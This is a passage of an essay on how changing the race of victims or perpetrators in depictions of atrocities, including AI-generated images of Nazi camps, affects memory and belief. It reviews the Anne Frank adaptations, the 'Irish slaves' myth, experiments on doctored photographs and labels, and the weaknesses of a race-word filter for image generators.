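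She objected to more than the missing references to Jews. The play made the diary's most famous line, about people being good at heart, the message of the whole story. Anne wrote that line before her arrest, and a reader who takes it as her last word on humanity overlooks Bergen-Belsen and the people who sent her there, as well as her Jewishness.

Ozick and Buruma then argued on the letters page about whose side she had been on, and Ozick explained that her theme was "misappropriation". She wanted to guard against "vicarious identification", a phrase Buruma had used of Levin, who had visited the camps as a reporter in 1945 and came to see himself as Anne's double. On this view, a person can misappropriate a victim's suffering even while insisting on who the victim was. That makes Ozick's objection awkward for anyone who recasts victims to help an audience imagine itself in their place.

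Buruma corrected Ozick on one point. She had blamed Otto Frank for cutting a mention of Yom Kippur from the diary, but Buruma replied that the critical edition shows Anne took it out herself, while her father cut passages about her sexuality and her mother. Restoring the victims' identity can evidently distort history too. Buruma added that the newest version of the play had turned Dussel, the dentist in the attic, into an Orthodox Jew, which he was not.

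Buruma also offered the best defence of the 1955 play. He wrote that it stunned audiences in Germany because popular drama gets people to identify with characters, and a German who identifies with a Jewish victim gains at least some idea of the evil that was done. He accepted that historical accuracy suffers. But his defence works only if the audience knows that the victim is Jewish, as Germans in the 1950s almost certainly did. Boyette's students didn't realise she was Jewish, so they identified with a girl in an attic and learned much less about the Holocaust.

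### The "Irish slaves" myth

The "Irish slaves" myth puts Irish people in the place of enslaved Africans. In the seventeenth century, many Irish people went to the Caribbean and North America as indentured servants, bound to a master for a number of years. Some were forced to go, and conditions could be terrible. But their service was temporary, and their children were not born into it. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center (2016), which monitors extremist groups in the United States, the myth is that these people were the first slaves in the Americas and that liberal historians have hidden this.

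Liam Hogan, a librarian in Limerick, has done most of the tracing and refuting of the "Irish slaves" myth. His series of seven articles examines the myth's pictures, its numbers and several of its stories. One article is about the *Zong*, a British slave ship whose crew threw more than 130 Africans overboard in 1781. Some written versions of the myth recast the victims by keeping the massacre but replacing the Africans with Irish people.

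Memes about forgotten Irish slaves usually add captions to old photographs, paintings and engravings "from all over the world", according to GBH's *The Curious Origins of the Irish Slaves Myth* (2017). Atlanta Black Star reported that Hogan and the historian Matthew Reilly, who has studied the poor white community of Barbados, debunked one photograph that a Tea Party member had tweeted in 2013. Other versions use photographs of twentieth-century child labourers or Holocaust victims, which erases two groups at once. No photograph could show what these captions claim, because the camera was invented more than a century after the period in question.

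None of this stopped the memes from spreading. Hogan told The Christian Science Monitor (*No, the Irish were not slaves in the Americas*) that, on a conservative estimate, tens of millions of people had come across the claim on social media. This is his own, probably rough, estimate of how many people saw the claim, not how many believed it.

People mostly use the myth of Irish slavery to dismiss Black Americans' real claims, rather than to ask for anything on behalf of the Irish. GBH gives the typical message as "Our ancestors suffered and we got over it, why can't you?" According to Pacific Standard's *No, the Irish Were Not Slaves Too*, people bring up the myth when a conversation turns to reparations or affirmative action, reasoning that if the Irish rose from slavery to prosperity without help, Black Americans can do the same.

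Some people who share the "Irish slave" myth mean no harm. The Southern Poverty Law Center was more worried about people adopting it as a point of "Irish pride" than about neo-Nazis using it, presumably because far more people are open to it in that form. Full Fact, a British fact-checker, rated the claim false after checking Facebook posts in *The “Irish slave” myth has been widely discredited*.

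The myth shows that a rival claim can reach a very large audience, though it is hard to say how much the pictures contributed. A researcher who finds the original of a mislabelled photograph can show that the people in it were miners or Barbadian fishermen, but an AI-generated picture of white people in chains on a sugar plantation has no original to find. The user who made it may have wanted an illustration for a novel, but others could use it in the meme without editing it.

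### Does calling it a human tragedy change what victims ask for?

Psychologists have tested part of the argument, the claim that describing a crime against a group as a crime among human beings weakens that group's case for recognition.

Michael Wohl and Nyla Branscombe (2005) ran four experiments, three with Jewish North Americans and one with Native Canadians. They had Jewish participants think of the Holocaust either as something Germans did to Jews or as something humans did to other humans. They then asked how willing participants were to forgive Germans living today, and how guilty those Germans should feel for their group's past. Those given the second description were more forgiving and assigned less guilt. Native Canadians responded similarly when the other group was white Canadians. The broader description apparently had this effect because it made the crime against the participants'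 own group seem less unique.

Later research found that when victims of historical atrocities think of themselves as part of a common humanity, they forgive the perpetrators more but are less inclined to take collective action, according to a summary in *The effect of common humanity on forgiveness and collective action* (2026). The paper reports three new experiments testing how widely this pattern holds, and the rest of its title states that the effect "does not generalise to all victim groups".

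These results fit the third step of the argument quite well. Wohl and Branscombe did not hide that the victims were Jews, and the participants would have known anyway. Changing the description still made them expect less of Germans.

But the experiments tested wording, not images, and the participants were members of the victim group, who know the history from their families. Most people who see a recast picture will be outsiders. Those who don't know who the victims were might react more strongly than these participants, or might not react at all because they had no prior view about German guilt.

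The effect is not obviously bad. Many people would be pleased to hear that Jews and Germans born after the war could be reconciled by an emphasis on what they share. Stressing a group's particular suffering also has drawbacks. In his doctoral thesis, *The effect of social categorization and Holocaust salience on forgiveness*, Wohl also examined how reminding Jewish participants of the Holocaust affects their views of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. He concluded that reminders of past victimisation have a detrimental effect on how people see present conflicts. Victims who decide to think of the Holocaust as a human crime give something up freely, so the reasonable worry is that people who make images without the victims take that choice away from them.

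### What universalising achieved

Jeffrey Alexander, a sociologist at Yale, gives the strongest reason to think that universalising can be a gain. In his essay "On the Social Construction of Moral Universals", he asks how the murder of Europe's Jews became a "generalized symbol of human suffering and moral evil". In 1945 people saw it as one of the crimes of Nazism, a horror that the post-war world would leave behind with the defeated regime. Large audiences with no connection to the victims later came to treat it as a tragedy that concerned them, partly because of dramas about individuals, such as the Anne Frank play.

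The change had practical consequences. According to the summary of a lecture by Alexander in Texas Tech University's *Cultural Trauma, Social Solidarity and Moral Responsibility*, the Holocaust supplied a new model of moral responsibility that influenced how societies understood other suffering, from colonialism to American racism. In *Culture, Trauma, Morality and Solidarity*, Alexander also links how a group comes to see an event as a trauma to its readiness to take political responsibility. If he is right, remembrance of the Holocaust only by Jews, as a crime that concerned only Jews, would have done less for everyone else and perhaps less for Jews.

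This is a serious reply to Ozick, and it explains why Otto Frank's wish was not foolish. But it doesn't justify the Babyn Yar inscription. On Alexander's account, people generalised from the Holocaust because they had come to see it as a unique event. They knew what had happened to the Jews and then compared it with something else. The inscription described the victims as inhabitants of Kiev, so nobody could draw a lesson about antisemitism from it.

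A poem about the same ravine identified the victims much more clearly. Yevgeny Yevtushenko, a Russian who was not Jewish, published "Babi Yar" in 1961. It opens with the complaint that no monument stands there. "Now I seem to be a Jew," he writes, and he imagines himself as a Jew in ancient Egypt and on the cross. He put a non-Jew among the victims, roughly as a recast image does, but the poem still makes clear that the Germans murdered Jews at Babyn Yar.

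Victim groups can also recognise each other's suffering without giving up their own. Psychologists call this sense of similarity "inclusive victim consciousness", and Johanna Vollhardt and colleagues (2016) found that it predicted support for refugees and immigrants among members of minority groups. In *Reclaiming Anne Frank for Holocaust Remembrance*, Seeman quotes with some unease the playwright Tamara Micner, who said that talk of inherited trauma in indigenous and Asian Canadian communities had reminded her that Jews "are not alone". Micner's comparison keeps each group's name and history, but a picture that turns one group into the other shows only one of them, so the comparison is lost.

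### A Latino cast in the attic

In September 2018 a small theatre in Los Angeles staged *The Diary of Anne Frank* with Latino actors as the people in hiding. The director, Stan Zimmerman, who is Jewish, had seen a CNN report about a Jewish woman in the city who sheltered a mother and her children after immigration officers deported the father. He cast actors from another vulnerable group as the victims, and openly wanted the audience to think of both groups.

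The reaction was furious, partly because Breitbart and other outlets wrongly reported that the play would turn the Nazis into agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Zimmerman told The Forward, in *No, That New ‘Anne Frank’ Production Doesn’t Cast Nazis As ICE*, that the script was word for word that of the 1997 Broadway revival. He thought the play's publicity, which used photographs of ICE, may have started the story. A columnist in The Jewish Star looked into the reports and concluded that they were wrong. Zimmerman still received messages that called him a Nazi and a Holocaust denier.

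Seeman, whose family has a connection to Meyer Levin, makes a more careful version of the charge. He asks whether "de-Judaizing" the story harms Jews, and discusses Zimmerman's production as an example. He answers the question in Ozick's title by saying that Jews own Anne Frank. Wendy Rosenfield had made a similar case earlier in 2018 against two multiracial productions in Pennsylvania, neither of which she had seen. In Broad Street Review's *The All Lives Matter-ing of Anne Frank*, she points out that the Nazis had to make Jews wear yellow stars because they looked much like their neighbours. An attic full of visibly different people obscures that fact, along with the lesson that looking like everyone else did not save the Franks. She thinks audiences can work out for themselves how the story applies to the Rohingya or the Uyghurs.

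Zimmerman answered that he had drawn only one parallel, between safe houses then and now. "There's no way you can compare anything to the Holocaust," he told Jewish Journal in *New Anne Frank Production Broadens Holocaust Message*. He also asked who gets to decide what a Jew looks like. The actress who played Anne's sister was an Ashkenazi Jew whose mother had grown up in Mexico.

He has since become bolder about the comparison. In Playbill's *Latine The Diary of Anne Frank Sets Los Angeles Return*, he recalls people telling him that comparing family separation at the border with the Nazis was an overreaction, and adds that, given the situation in many American cities, "the phrase 'never again' is today". The critics' fear of a slide from one history to another now seems less far-fetched than it did in 2018.

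Even so, I would hesitate to call the production erasure, and so would a fair-minded critic who had read the script.

Wendy Kesselman's 1997 version is closer to the diary than the original play, according to the Anne Frank Fonds, the foundation Otto Frank set up in Basel. It contains Hebrew prayers and makes clear that the people in hiding are Jews. The 1955 production had none of the casting that Rosenfield and Seeman object to, yet its script did much more to remove the Jews from the story. Rosenfield herself mentions a worse case, the 2017 Dutch play *Behind the House*, which never mentioned Jews or Nazis.

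Defenders of one of the Pennsylvania productions relied on the same kind of evidence. American Theatre reports that Boyette was nervous about the production until she saw the lobby's photographs of the real families. Tiferet Berenbaum, a Black rabbi, said that the staging let Jews of colour see themselves in Jewish history. Joel Fabian, a Holocaust survivor, questioned the very idea of looking Jewish. He described a camp where the Germans held 350 American soldiers, of whom only 65 were Jews, and "the rest of them looked Jewish to the Nazis".

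There is also a little evidence that Zimmerman's casting extended concern in the direction he wanted. Genesis Ochoa and David Gurrola, the Mexican American teenagers who played Anne and Peter, had never read the diary. Ochoa had not learned about the Holocaust at school, and Gurrola remembered "maybe a page" in his history book. Both came to the story through the play, and Gurrola connected it with relatives whom the authorities had deported. But the two had spent weeks with the script, and the cast planned to visit the city's Holocaust museum, while nobody seems to have asked audiences what they took away.

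An AI picture of a Latino family hiding in an Amsterdam attic would have none of the prayers, lobby photographs or programme notes of Zimmerman's play. Unlike *Hamilton*, which recast the slaveholders and left out the people they enslaved, the play kept its victims Jewish in everything except the casting, and it had two hours to do so. A picture has only what is in the frame and any caption that stays with it. It might work much as the play did if each coat had a yellow star and the caption named the Franks. Otherwise, a viewer would see a frightened family in an attic and have no reason to think of Jews.

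## Whether altered images change what people believe about the past

Most of the case against changing the race of either perpetrators or victims depends on the assumption that people who see a false picture of the past will come to believe something false about it. A picture of a Latino family in an Amsterdam attic erases nothing for a viewer who already knows who hid there and why. A picture of a Jewish slave trader does most of its damage if it creates or strengthens the false belief that Jews ran the trade. Some harm may not depend on beliefs about history, such as the harsher attitudes that Gilliam and Iyengar measured in *Prime Suspects*.

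Psychologists have tested several times whether altered images change what people believe about the past, but almost never by changing the race of the people shown. They have added rioters to a picture of a peaceful march, shown students inaccurate historical films, and used AI to edit pictures that people had looked at a few minutes earlier.

### Doctored photographs of protests

*Changing History* (Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus, 2007) tested whether altered photographs can change how people remember public events. The researchers used pictures of two protests. They added crowds on both sides of the famous image of a lone man facing a row of tanks in Beijing in 1989. They also added "riot police and a menacing, masked protester" (Live Science, *Fake Photos Alter Real Memories*) to a picture of a peaceful march in Rome in 2003 against the war in Iraq.

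The first participants were 187 students at two Italian universities. According to a teaching summary, *Sacchi et al. (2007) Changing history*, each student saw a real or doctored version of both photographs in a printed questionnaire, with a caption naming the event, and then answered questions from memory. Of those who saw the doctored Rome photograph, 67% said there had been injuries, compared with 34% of those who saw the real one. They also rated the march as more violent. Students who saw the Beijing photograph with the added crowd gave higher estimates of how many people took part, but they did not rate the event as more violent. They seem to have changed their beliefs only about the details that the picture showed.

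UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007) reports that a second round with 112 people aged 50 to 84 gave similar results, bringing the total to 299 participants. The doctored picture of Rome affected intentions as well as memory, making those who saw it less willing to join a similar demonstration.

These are large effects for a single photograph, but the participants answered soon after seeing it, and the researchers did not test them again. The participants also had little reason to distrust a picture in a university questionnaire. Only 52% of the students who saw the doctored Rome photograph said they were highly familiar with the event, compared with 74% of those who saw the real one. Perhaps the doctored picture didn't match what some students remembered, and they concluded that they had forgotten the riot. Somebody who scrolls past a strange picture of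 SS guards has less reason to trust it.

People also accept false pictures more readily when they like the message. Robert Nash, a psychologist at Aston University, summarises an experiment by Frenda and colleagues (2013) that used doctored photographs of political events that never happened, such as Barack Obama shaking hands with the former president of Iran. Nearly half of the participants said they remembered the event, and they were more likely to say so when it suited their politics. If the same is true of older history, a picture of Jewish slave traders would convince mainly people already inclined to believe the accusation. That would limit how many people it convinced, but they would also be the people most likely to act on it.

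### Films that contradict the textbook

Some historical films come closer to recasting because they change who did something. In *U-571*, American sailors set out to capture an Enigma cipher machine from a German submarine, although the British navy actually captured the material used to break the code. In *The Last Samurai*, American soldiers train the Japanese army, but Japan had hired French advisers. *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning* (Butler, Zaromb and colleagues, 2009) tested what students learn from inaccurate history, using nine films that included these two.

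The students read short, accurate texts about historical topics and watched clips of about five minutes from films on the same topics. Each clip contained one fact that agreed with the text and one error that contradicted it. A week later, the students answered questions about the texts. The two experiments involved 108 students in total, according to Live Science's *Students Recall More Hollywood than History*.

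When a historical film agreed with a text they had read, students remembered about 50% more correct facts than if they had only read the text. When the two disagreed, students often gave the film's version, in some cases as much as half the time, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Historical movies help students learn*. They were often confident about these wrong answers. Jarrett (2009) reports in *Movies like Elizabeth I can help students learn history* that some of the 54 students in the second experiment misremembered reading the false fact in the text.

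This is more troubling than the Italian result because the false memories lasted a week and the students had read the correct account. Most people who come across a recast picture will have no accurate text beside it and may never have read one.

The researchers also warned some students that popular films can be inaccurate, warned others about the specific error in the clip, and gave the rest no warning. The general warning made little or no difference. The specific one "substantially reduced" students' errors, according to the paper's abstract, while Butler told his university's press office that it removed them completely. Scientific American's *I Learned It at the Movies* gives the example of a specific warning that the filmmaker has changed the hero's nationality from French to American.

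According to Scientific American, students who heard a specific warning "tagged" the detail as false in memory, and so remembered the true version when asked. A general warning leaves students to find the error themselves, which they cannot do if they have never heard of the French advisers, however sceptical they are of Hollywood.

Asking students to look for errors doesn't seem to solve this problem. In a follow-up, *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning: Mnemonic effects of monitoring misinformation*, researchers told some students to watch the clips for inaccuracies, as history teachers often ask their classes to do. These students took in as much misinformation as the others. Butler told Live Science that even people given a specific warning might, over a longer period, forget it and remember the false fact.

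The film experiments are limited as evidence about recasting. A clip has dialogue and a plot, so it may be more memorable than a still picture. The published summaries don't separate changes of nationality from other errors, such as Mozart's bad manners in *Amadeus*. *U-571* and *The Last Samurai* also change the nationality of people who did something useful or adventurous, so experiments with those films don't show whether viewers would blame the wrong nation for a crime.

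### AI edits and false memories

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI-edited pictures can replace people's memories of the originals. It is the only one of these experiments known to have changed anybody's ethnicity, and it did so in a single picture of a runner. Its co-author Elizabeth Loftus also worked on the earlier Italian experiment.

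The researchers showed 200 Americans 24 pictures for two minutes, including everyday scenes, news pictures and documentary or archive material. The participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes and saw a second set, which differed across four groups. For two of the groups, the researchers had used AI to change 12 of the 24 pictures, for example by adding a military vehicle, removing melting ice or changing a runner's ethnicity. Participants then answered one question about each original picture. The table gives the results for the 12 pictures that had edited versions.

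| What participants saw the second time | False memories, out of 12 | False memories about people |
|---|---|---|
| The original pictures | 2.3 (19%) | 19% |
| AI videos made from the originals | 2.8 (24%) | 24% |
| AI-edited pictures | 3.8 (31%) | 42% |
| AI videos made from the edited pictures | 4.6 (39%) | 45% |

The last column covers pictures in which the edit changed a person. Participants who saw these edits as still pictures had false memories more than twice as often as those who saw the originals again. This column is the most relevant to recasting, but it combines the change to the runner's ethnicity with other changes, such as those to a woman's expression and the gender of someone in a group. The researchers report no separate result for the runner.

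Participants who saw videos of edited pictures were also more confident in their false memories, rating their confidence at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.5 in the control group. Neither familiarity with AI filters nor scepticism about the media made a significant difference. Younger people were slightly more susceptible.

The experiment measured memory for a picture that participants had seen a few minutes earlier among two dozen others, so some of them may have confused the two versions. Its figures don't show what share of people would believe a recast picture of a concentration camp. A belief about who ran Auschwitz comes from school, books, films and family, so it is probably harder to change than the memory of a runner. Someone who doesn't know the history has no original memory for the picture to replace, and the picture may be the first information they receive. None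 of these experiments tested that situation.

Some newer evidence suggests that AI can change people's broad moral judgements about the past, as well as their beliefs about single details. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), participants talked to an AI system built from historical texts and limited to the world as it stood in 1930. Afterwards they rated people of a hundred years ago less positively, while their ratings of people today did not change. Their views changed more about what people in 1930 valued than about how well those people lived up to their values. But the system's text drew on real sources from the period and may have made participants' beliefs more accurate, so the study leaves open what effect a false picture would have.

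### Would a label help?

A common proposal is to put a provenance label on AI pictures, either a visible notice or embedded data indicating that AI made or altered them. Nash's experiment in *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs* gives some reason to doubt that a visible notice is enough.

Nash tested 203 British adults in 2013 on their memories of the previous year's Olympic torch relay. One group saw a real photograph of a runner passing cheering crowds. Another saw a version in which a graphic artist had added protest placards and riot police and made the runner look worried. A third group saw the same doctored picture with a prominent notice in the corner reading "This image has been Photoshopped". Both groups that saw a doctored picture estimated that protesters made up a larger share of the crowd than the group that saw the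 real one did, and they thought that the relay had gone less smoothly and that the police had controlled the crowds less well. The answers of the two doctored-picture groups did not differ significantly.

Some people may have missed or misunderstood the notice, but most had probably read it, since 27 of 32 volunteers in a small pilot could repeat its gist. In two further experiments on the royal wedding of 2011, Nash replaced the notice with deliberately bad editing, which left one police motorcycle without a front wheel. The clumsy picture still affected people's beliefs about as much as the convincing one.

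His explanation is that, besides serving as evidence, a picture helps people imagine an event and makes it feel familiar later, when they may no longer remember where the feeling came from. This weakens the objection that a picture of Black SS guards is too absurd to fool anyone. People who laugh at the picture may still find the idea slightly less strange a year later.

However, Nash's effects were small and appeared on only three of the nine questions about the torch relay. With around 70 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the notice. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, every group saw the label "AI-enhanced image" on the second set of pictures, including the group that saw the original pictures again. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that such labels may not be enough. The experiment shows that false memories can form despite a label, but it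 can't show how many more would have formed without one.

*Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* cites a meta-analysis to support the claim that many kinds of warning reliably reduce the influence of misinformation on memory, including warnings given after people have seen it. Warnings that identify the misleading details work better than those that don't, as they did in Butler's classroom experiments.

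Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025) tested advice on spotting fakes in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*. They asked 1,012 Americans to rate 40 headlines from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). Half were real headlines with real photographs, and half were false headlines with AI-generated pictures. Beforehand, one group read general tips, such as being sceptical and noticing one's emotions. Another read specific tips about AI images, such as looking for extra fingers and garbled text. A control group read no tips.

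Specific tips lowered the average belief in false headlines from 4.35 to 3.62, but they also lowered belief in real ones from 4.90 to 4.40, so the gap between the two grew by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. General tips lowered belief in both kinds of headline by similar amounts and did not help people tell them apart. Extra fingers are also becoming a less useful clue that an image is AI-generated as image generators improve, and looking for them does not help people judge whether those pictured have the right ethnicity.

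Research on labels for written text may not carry over to pictures. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a representative sample of British adults and labelled an article as AI-generated for half of them. The label made the article seem less accurate but had "limited broader effects". *Labeling AI-generated media online* argues that labels may work quite differently on images, because people worry that AI images seem to prove that something happened.

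Labels can also do harm when the picture supports something true. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action when artificial origin is suspected* tested realistic pictures of floods, fires and hurricanes next to a call to action, with and without a notice that AI had created them. The pictures reduced support for climate action when viewers suspected they were artificial. If a charity or museum illustrated a real massacre with an accurate AI picture, viewers who suspected the picture was artificial might also become less willing to support the cause.

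Together, these experiments support labels that specify what is false. Such labels are easier to write when a user has requested the recasting. A film student or fact-checker has to work out what a picture got wrong, but the AI system that made it can use the user's request to identify the change. It could add a caption such as "The SS did not admit Black men; the user asked for this change." Nobody seems to have tested a caption like this on a recast picture, and anyone who reposts the picture can crop it out.

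### The memorials' letter and the posts on Facebook

On 13 January 2026, German memorials and archives published an open letter about AI-generated pictures of Nazi camps. In the English text, which the Arolsen Archives published, the signatories complain of a surge in "AI slop" (mass-produced AI content) showing invented scenes in concentration camps. They include the memorials at Bergen-Belsen, Buchenwald and Dachau and the Jewish Museum Berlin.

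According to the letter, some people make these pictures for clicks and advertising revenue, while others use them to dilute historical facts, "shift victim and perpetrator roles", or spread revisionist narratives. Shifting roles could mean changing the race of victims or perpetrators, but it could equally mean presenting Germans mainly as victims. The letter doesn't give an example of it. Its examples are a supposed reunion between prisoners and their liberators and children crying behind barbed wire, and neither involves changing anybody's race.

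It makes five demands of social media companies. They should work with memorials and other experts to get better at detecting misinformation about the Holocaust. They should act against AI content that distorts history rather than wait for users to report it. Users should be able to report such content as misinformation, and accounts that spread it should earn no money from the platform. Platforms should also label all AI-generated content and remove any that breaks the labelling rule.

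The memorials also warn that these pictures lead people to doubt authentic historical documents. Guo and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect support, since advice about fakes made people less willing to believe real photographs as well as fake ones. Such doubt matters for Holocaust education, which relies heavily on surviving photographs.

The letter is testimony from people who know the subject well, but it contains no figures. Later that year, Possin (2026) provided some in *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* ("AI slop writes history"), an analysis of 100 AI-generated Facebook posts from 1 June to 7 August 2026, half of them images and half videos. The memorial at Neuengamme, a former concentration camp in Hamburg, published the analysis.

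Meta, which owns Facebook, had labelled 34% of the posts as AI-generated, including 52% of the images but only 16% of the videos. Some of the others had a watermark, a notice from the account or a prominent user comment identifying them as AI-generated. About 40% of the posts had no sign that AI had made them. A stricter rule of the kind the memorials want would therefore affect many posts, although Nash's results make it uncertain how much a label alone would affect viewers' beliefs.

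Possin classed 49% of the posts as photorealistic, meaning they could pass for newspaper photographs, and another 38% as "hyperrealistic", with the sharp, dramatic look of a feature film. Photorealism was more common among images and hyperrealism among videos. Sixty-one of the 100 posts were in black and white. Many of the posts look like a record of something that happened, and most have a caption naming a place, so their viewers are in a similar situation to the Italian students who answered questions about Rome.

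Few people seem to have reacted to any single post. The median post had 115 likes and four comments, and the most popular had 2,307 likes. Possin found the number of posts more worrying, since the sample alone came from 60 accounts. He also suspected that some of the activity came from bots.

The posts mostly sentimentalise the camps. A third showed prisoners helping or comforting each other, and 28% showed grateful survivors with Allied soldiers. Perpetrators appeared in 41% of the posts but were the focus of only 18%. Possin concludes that the pictures romanticise the Holocaust more than they play it down. One could call this universalising, since the stories are about courage and rescue and could be set in almost any prison, but that depends on whether the posts also say who the prisoners were.

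Possin recorded striped uniforms, which appeared in 81% of the posts, along with barbed wire, mud and suitcases. He reports no coding of the victims' ethnicity and doesn't give the share of posts that identified prisoners as Jews, Roma or anyone else, so his report can't show how common recasting or erasure is. The captions might have answered part of the question, because 96 of the posts had one and the median length was 104 words. But captions aren't a reliable safeguard, because Possin sometimes found the same text under different AI pictures.

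His sample was also exploratory, as he acknowledges. He started by searching for Neuengamme, added posts that Facebook's algorithm suggested, and tried to avoid taking too many from the same account. The percentages describe these 100 posts and may not hold for Facebook as a whole. He did not measure what viewers believed, so 115 likes on a post do not show how many of those people it misled.

*Examining AI-generated historical narratives and their reception* (2026) studies comments on TikTok videos that use AI to put the viewer inside a historical event, a format that became popular in spring 2025. It compares responses to videos about the Black Death and the Holocaust. Some creators of these videos say they research the history by asking ChatGPT, so they may introduce errors unintentionally. Comments give only a partial view of how people respond, because commenters are a small and unusual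 part of an audience and their comments don't reveal what they believed before they watched.

### An experiment that would separate the two kinds of recasting

None of these experiments changed the perpetrators' race in one picture and the victims' race in another, though such an experiment would not be hard to design. We found no other study that did this.

Researchers could use the Nanjing massacre, which many people outside East Asia know little about. They would make three AI pictures that were as similar as possible. The first would accurately show Japanese soldiers and Chinese civilians, the second would change only the soldiers to white Europeans, and the third would change only the civilians to white Europeans. Each participant would see one picture with the same short caption giving the place and year, and half would also see a label saying that AI had made the picture, for a total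 of six groups. A seventh group could read only the caption, to measure how many people guess wrongly without seeing a picture.

Researchers should question participants a week later, as in Butler's experiments, without showing them the picture again. Participants would first say in their own words who killed whom at Nanjing and why, since a multiple-choice list would suggest answers. They could then answer questions about their attitudes to each group.

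An experiment on altered images would need to track blank answers as closely as wrong ones. Shifting blame to another group produces a false belief that researchers can count, such as "Europeans did it". Exonerating the perpetrators or erasing the victims may only make people less able to say that the killers were Japanese or that the victims were Chinese. Counting only wrong answers would therefore make changing the victims' race look safer than it is.

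Suppose that 5% of people who see the accurate picture blame the wrong group, and that perpetrator recasting doubles this to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle bracket measures how much the answers would vary by chance, and the denominator is the difference squared. Six groups of 430 total about 2,600 people, which is feasible for an online survey. By the same formula, an experiment with 50 people per group and one question per person would probably detect the effect only if misattribution rose from 5% to about 24%. A small experiment that found no effect would therefore be weak evidence that recasting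 is harmless.

Testing the label takes more people. If the label removed the whole effect, bringing misattribution from 10% back to 5%, 430 people per group would again be enough. If it removed only half, leaving misattribution at 7.5%, the researchers would need about 2,000 per group. Adding a more specific label saying that the soldiers were in fact Japanese would be worth the expense, because the classroom experiments suggest that it would work better.

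A study of one event would not be enough to generalise from. Viewers would probably resist a false picture of Nazi guards more than one of Nanjing, and a picture of Jewish slave traders would test the effect of a false image that matches an existing accusation. Showing people these pictures is also harder to justify. Pataranutaporn and colleagues deliberately avoided material that might cause harm, and the same concern may be one reason nobody has tested recast atrocities. After the experiment, researchers would have to tell each participant exactly what was false in the picture, rather than say only that some images came from AI, because a similarly general warning failed in Butler's classroom study.

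## Requests that carry neither risk

Many pictures that combine race and atrocity need no correction, either because they are accurate or because nobody would mistake them for a record.

A request is low-risk only if viewers are unlikely to take the picture as a record of what happened and it does little or nothing to shift blame, exonerate the perpetrators, or erase the victims.

Each of these is a matter of degree. A charcoal drawing looks less like a record than a black-and-white photograph does, but people trust courtroom sketches. One wrongly cast guard among twenty shifts less blame than a whole wrongly cast squad. The same picture may be harmless in a history seminar and misleading on Facebook.

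A picture can be safe because it is accurate, so that taking it as a record does no harm, or because it is plainly invented, so that its inaccuracy matters much less. Most of the trouble comes from inaccurate pictures that look like records.

However, an obviously invented image can still be harmful. The cartoons of Jews in the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* spread accusations even though nobody mistook them for photographs, and a cartoon of Jewish slave traders could do the same.

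### Accurate pictures that look like recasting

During the Second World War, the German army formed a legion of Indian soldiers. In The Wire's *The Indian Legion of the German Armed Forces*, the historian Baijayanti Roy explains that the recruits had fought for Britain in Africa until the Germans and Italians captured them. Germany let them choose between remaining prisoners and joining the Wehrmacht. Most remained prisoners, but about 3,500 had joined by early 1943. They wore German uniforms with a leaping tiger badge on the right arm, patrolled the Atlantic coast near Bordeaux, and fought the French Resistance as they retreated in 1944. How brutally they behaved on that retreat is still disputed. The National Archives' *Subhas Chandra Bose and India at War* describes the legion as a small force set up by Bose, an Indian nationalist who had gone to Berlin for help against Britain.

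In August 1944 the Indian Legion became part of the Waffen-SS, the combat branch of the SS, but many of its men refused to wear the new uniform. A picture of an Indian soldier in the Waffen-SS can therefore be accurate, even though Himmler built the SS as a racial elite.

Germany also recruited Arab and African volunteers, many of them captured colonial troops, and one German-Arab battalion fought partisans in Greece from late 1943. Ross (2023) notes in *Bodies and Spaces* that the regime also drafted some mixed-race men, despite a citizenship law meant to keep the nation racially pure. These cases don't excuse the soldiers Gemini depicted in 2024, because the user had asked for a German soldier, not a member of one of these units.

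Some accurate pictures of victims also look like recasting. After the First World War, white German women in the Rhineland had 600 to 800 children with soldiers of the Allied occupation, mostly men from France's colonies. In the 1930s the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, ran a secret programme to sterilise these children. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, doctors had operated on at least 385 children and teenagers by the end of 1937, with no legal basis. A picture of a multiracial teenager in a German hospital in 1937 would show one of these victims, and a system that refused to make it would help keep their history hidden.

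Even a sympathetic picture of the Rhineland children could get their appearance wrong. Many of the fathers were North African or Asian, but Germans called them all Black. A picture in which every child looked West African would repeat that mistake.

In 1940, German soldiers also routinely separated captured French-African soldiers from white prisoners, abused the African soldiers and shot some of them, according to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of sources. An estimated 3,000 French-African soldiers died in May and June alone. If an image generator replaced these prisoners with white Frenchmen to correct a supposed error, it would itself change the victims' race.

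The same could happen to Roma. The Nazis excluded Romani children from state schools in 1941, and their race researchers measured Romani faces. A system that assumed all camp prisoners were Jewish might "correct" an image of a Romani family at Auschwitz, erasing one targeted group while trying to protect another.

The Nanjing Massacre is the simplest case. A user who specifies Japanese soldiers and Chinese civilians is asking for an accurate picture. If the user doesn't specify them, the system has to fill in those details and may get them wrong.

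### What a filter for race words would do

To prevent recasting, a developer might block any prompt that combines an atrocity with a racial or ethnic term. This filter would catch the best-known case but handle several others wrongly.

| Request | Would the filter block it? | Is it recasting? |
|---|---|---|
| Black guards at Dachau | Yes | Yes |
| Indian soldiers in German uniform fighting the Resistance, 1944 | Yes | No |
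| A Black teenager before a forced sterilisation, Germany, 1937 | Yes | No |
| A Romani family at Auschwitz | Yes | No |
| Japanese soldiers shooting Chinese civilians, Nanjing, 1937 | Yes | No |
| Guards at Dachau who all grew up in Lagos | No | Yes |

The developer could add Lagos to the list of blocked terms, but users would soon find another way to describe the guards. The filter would mostly frustrate people who had been precise about the history.

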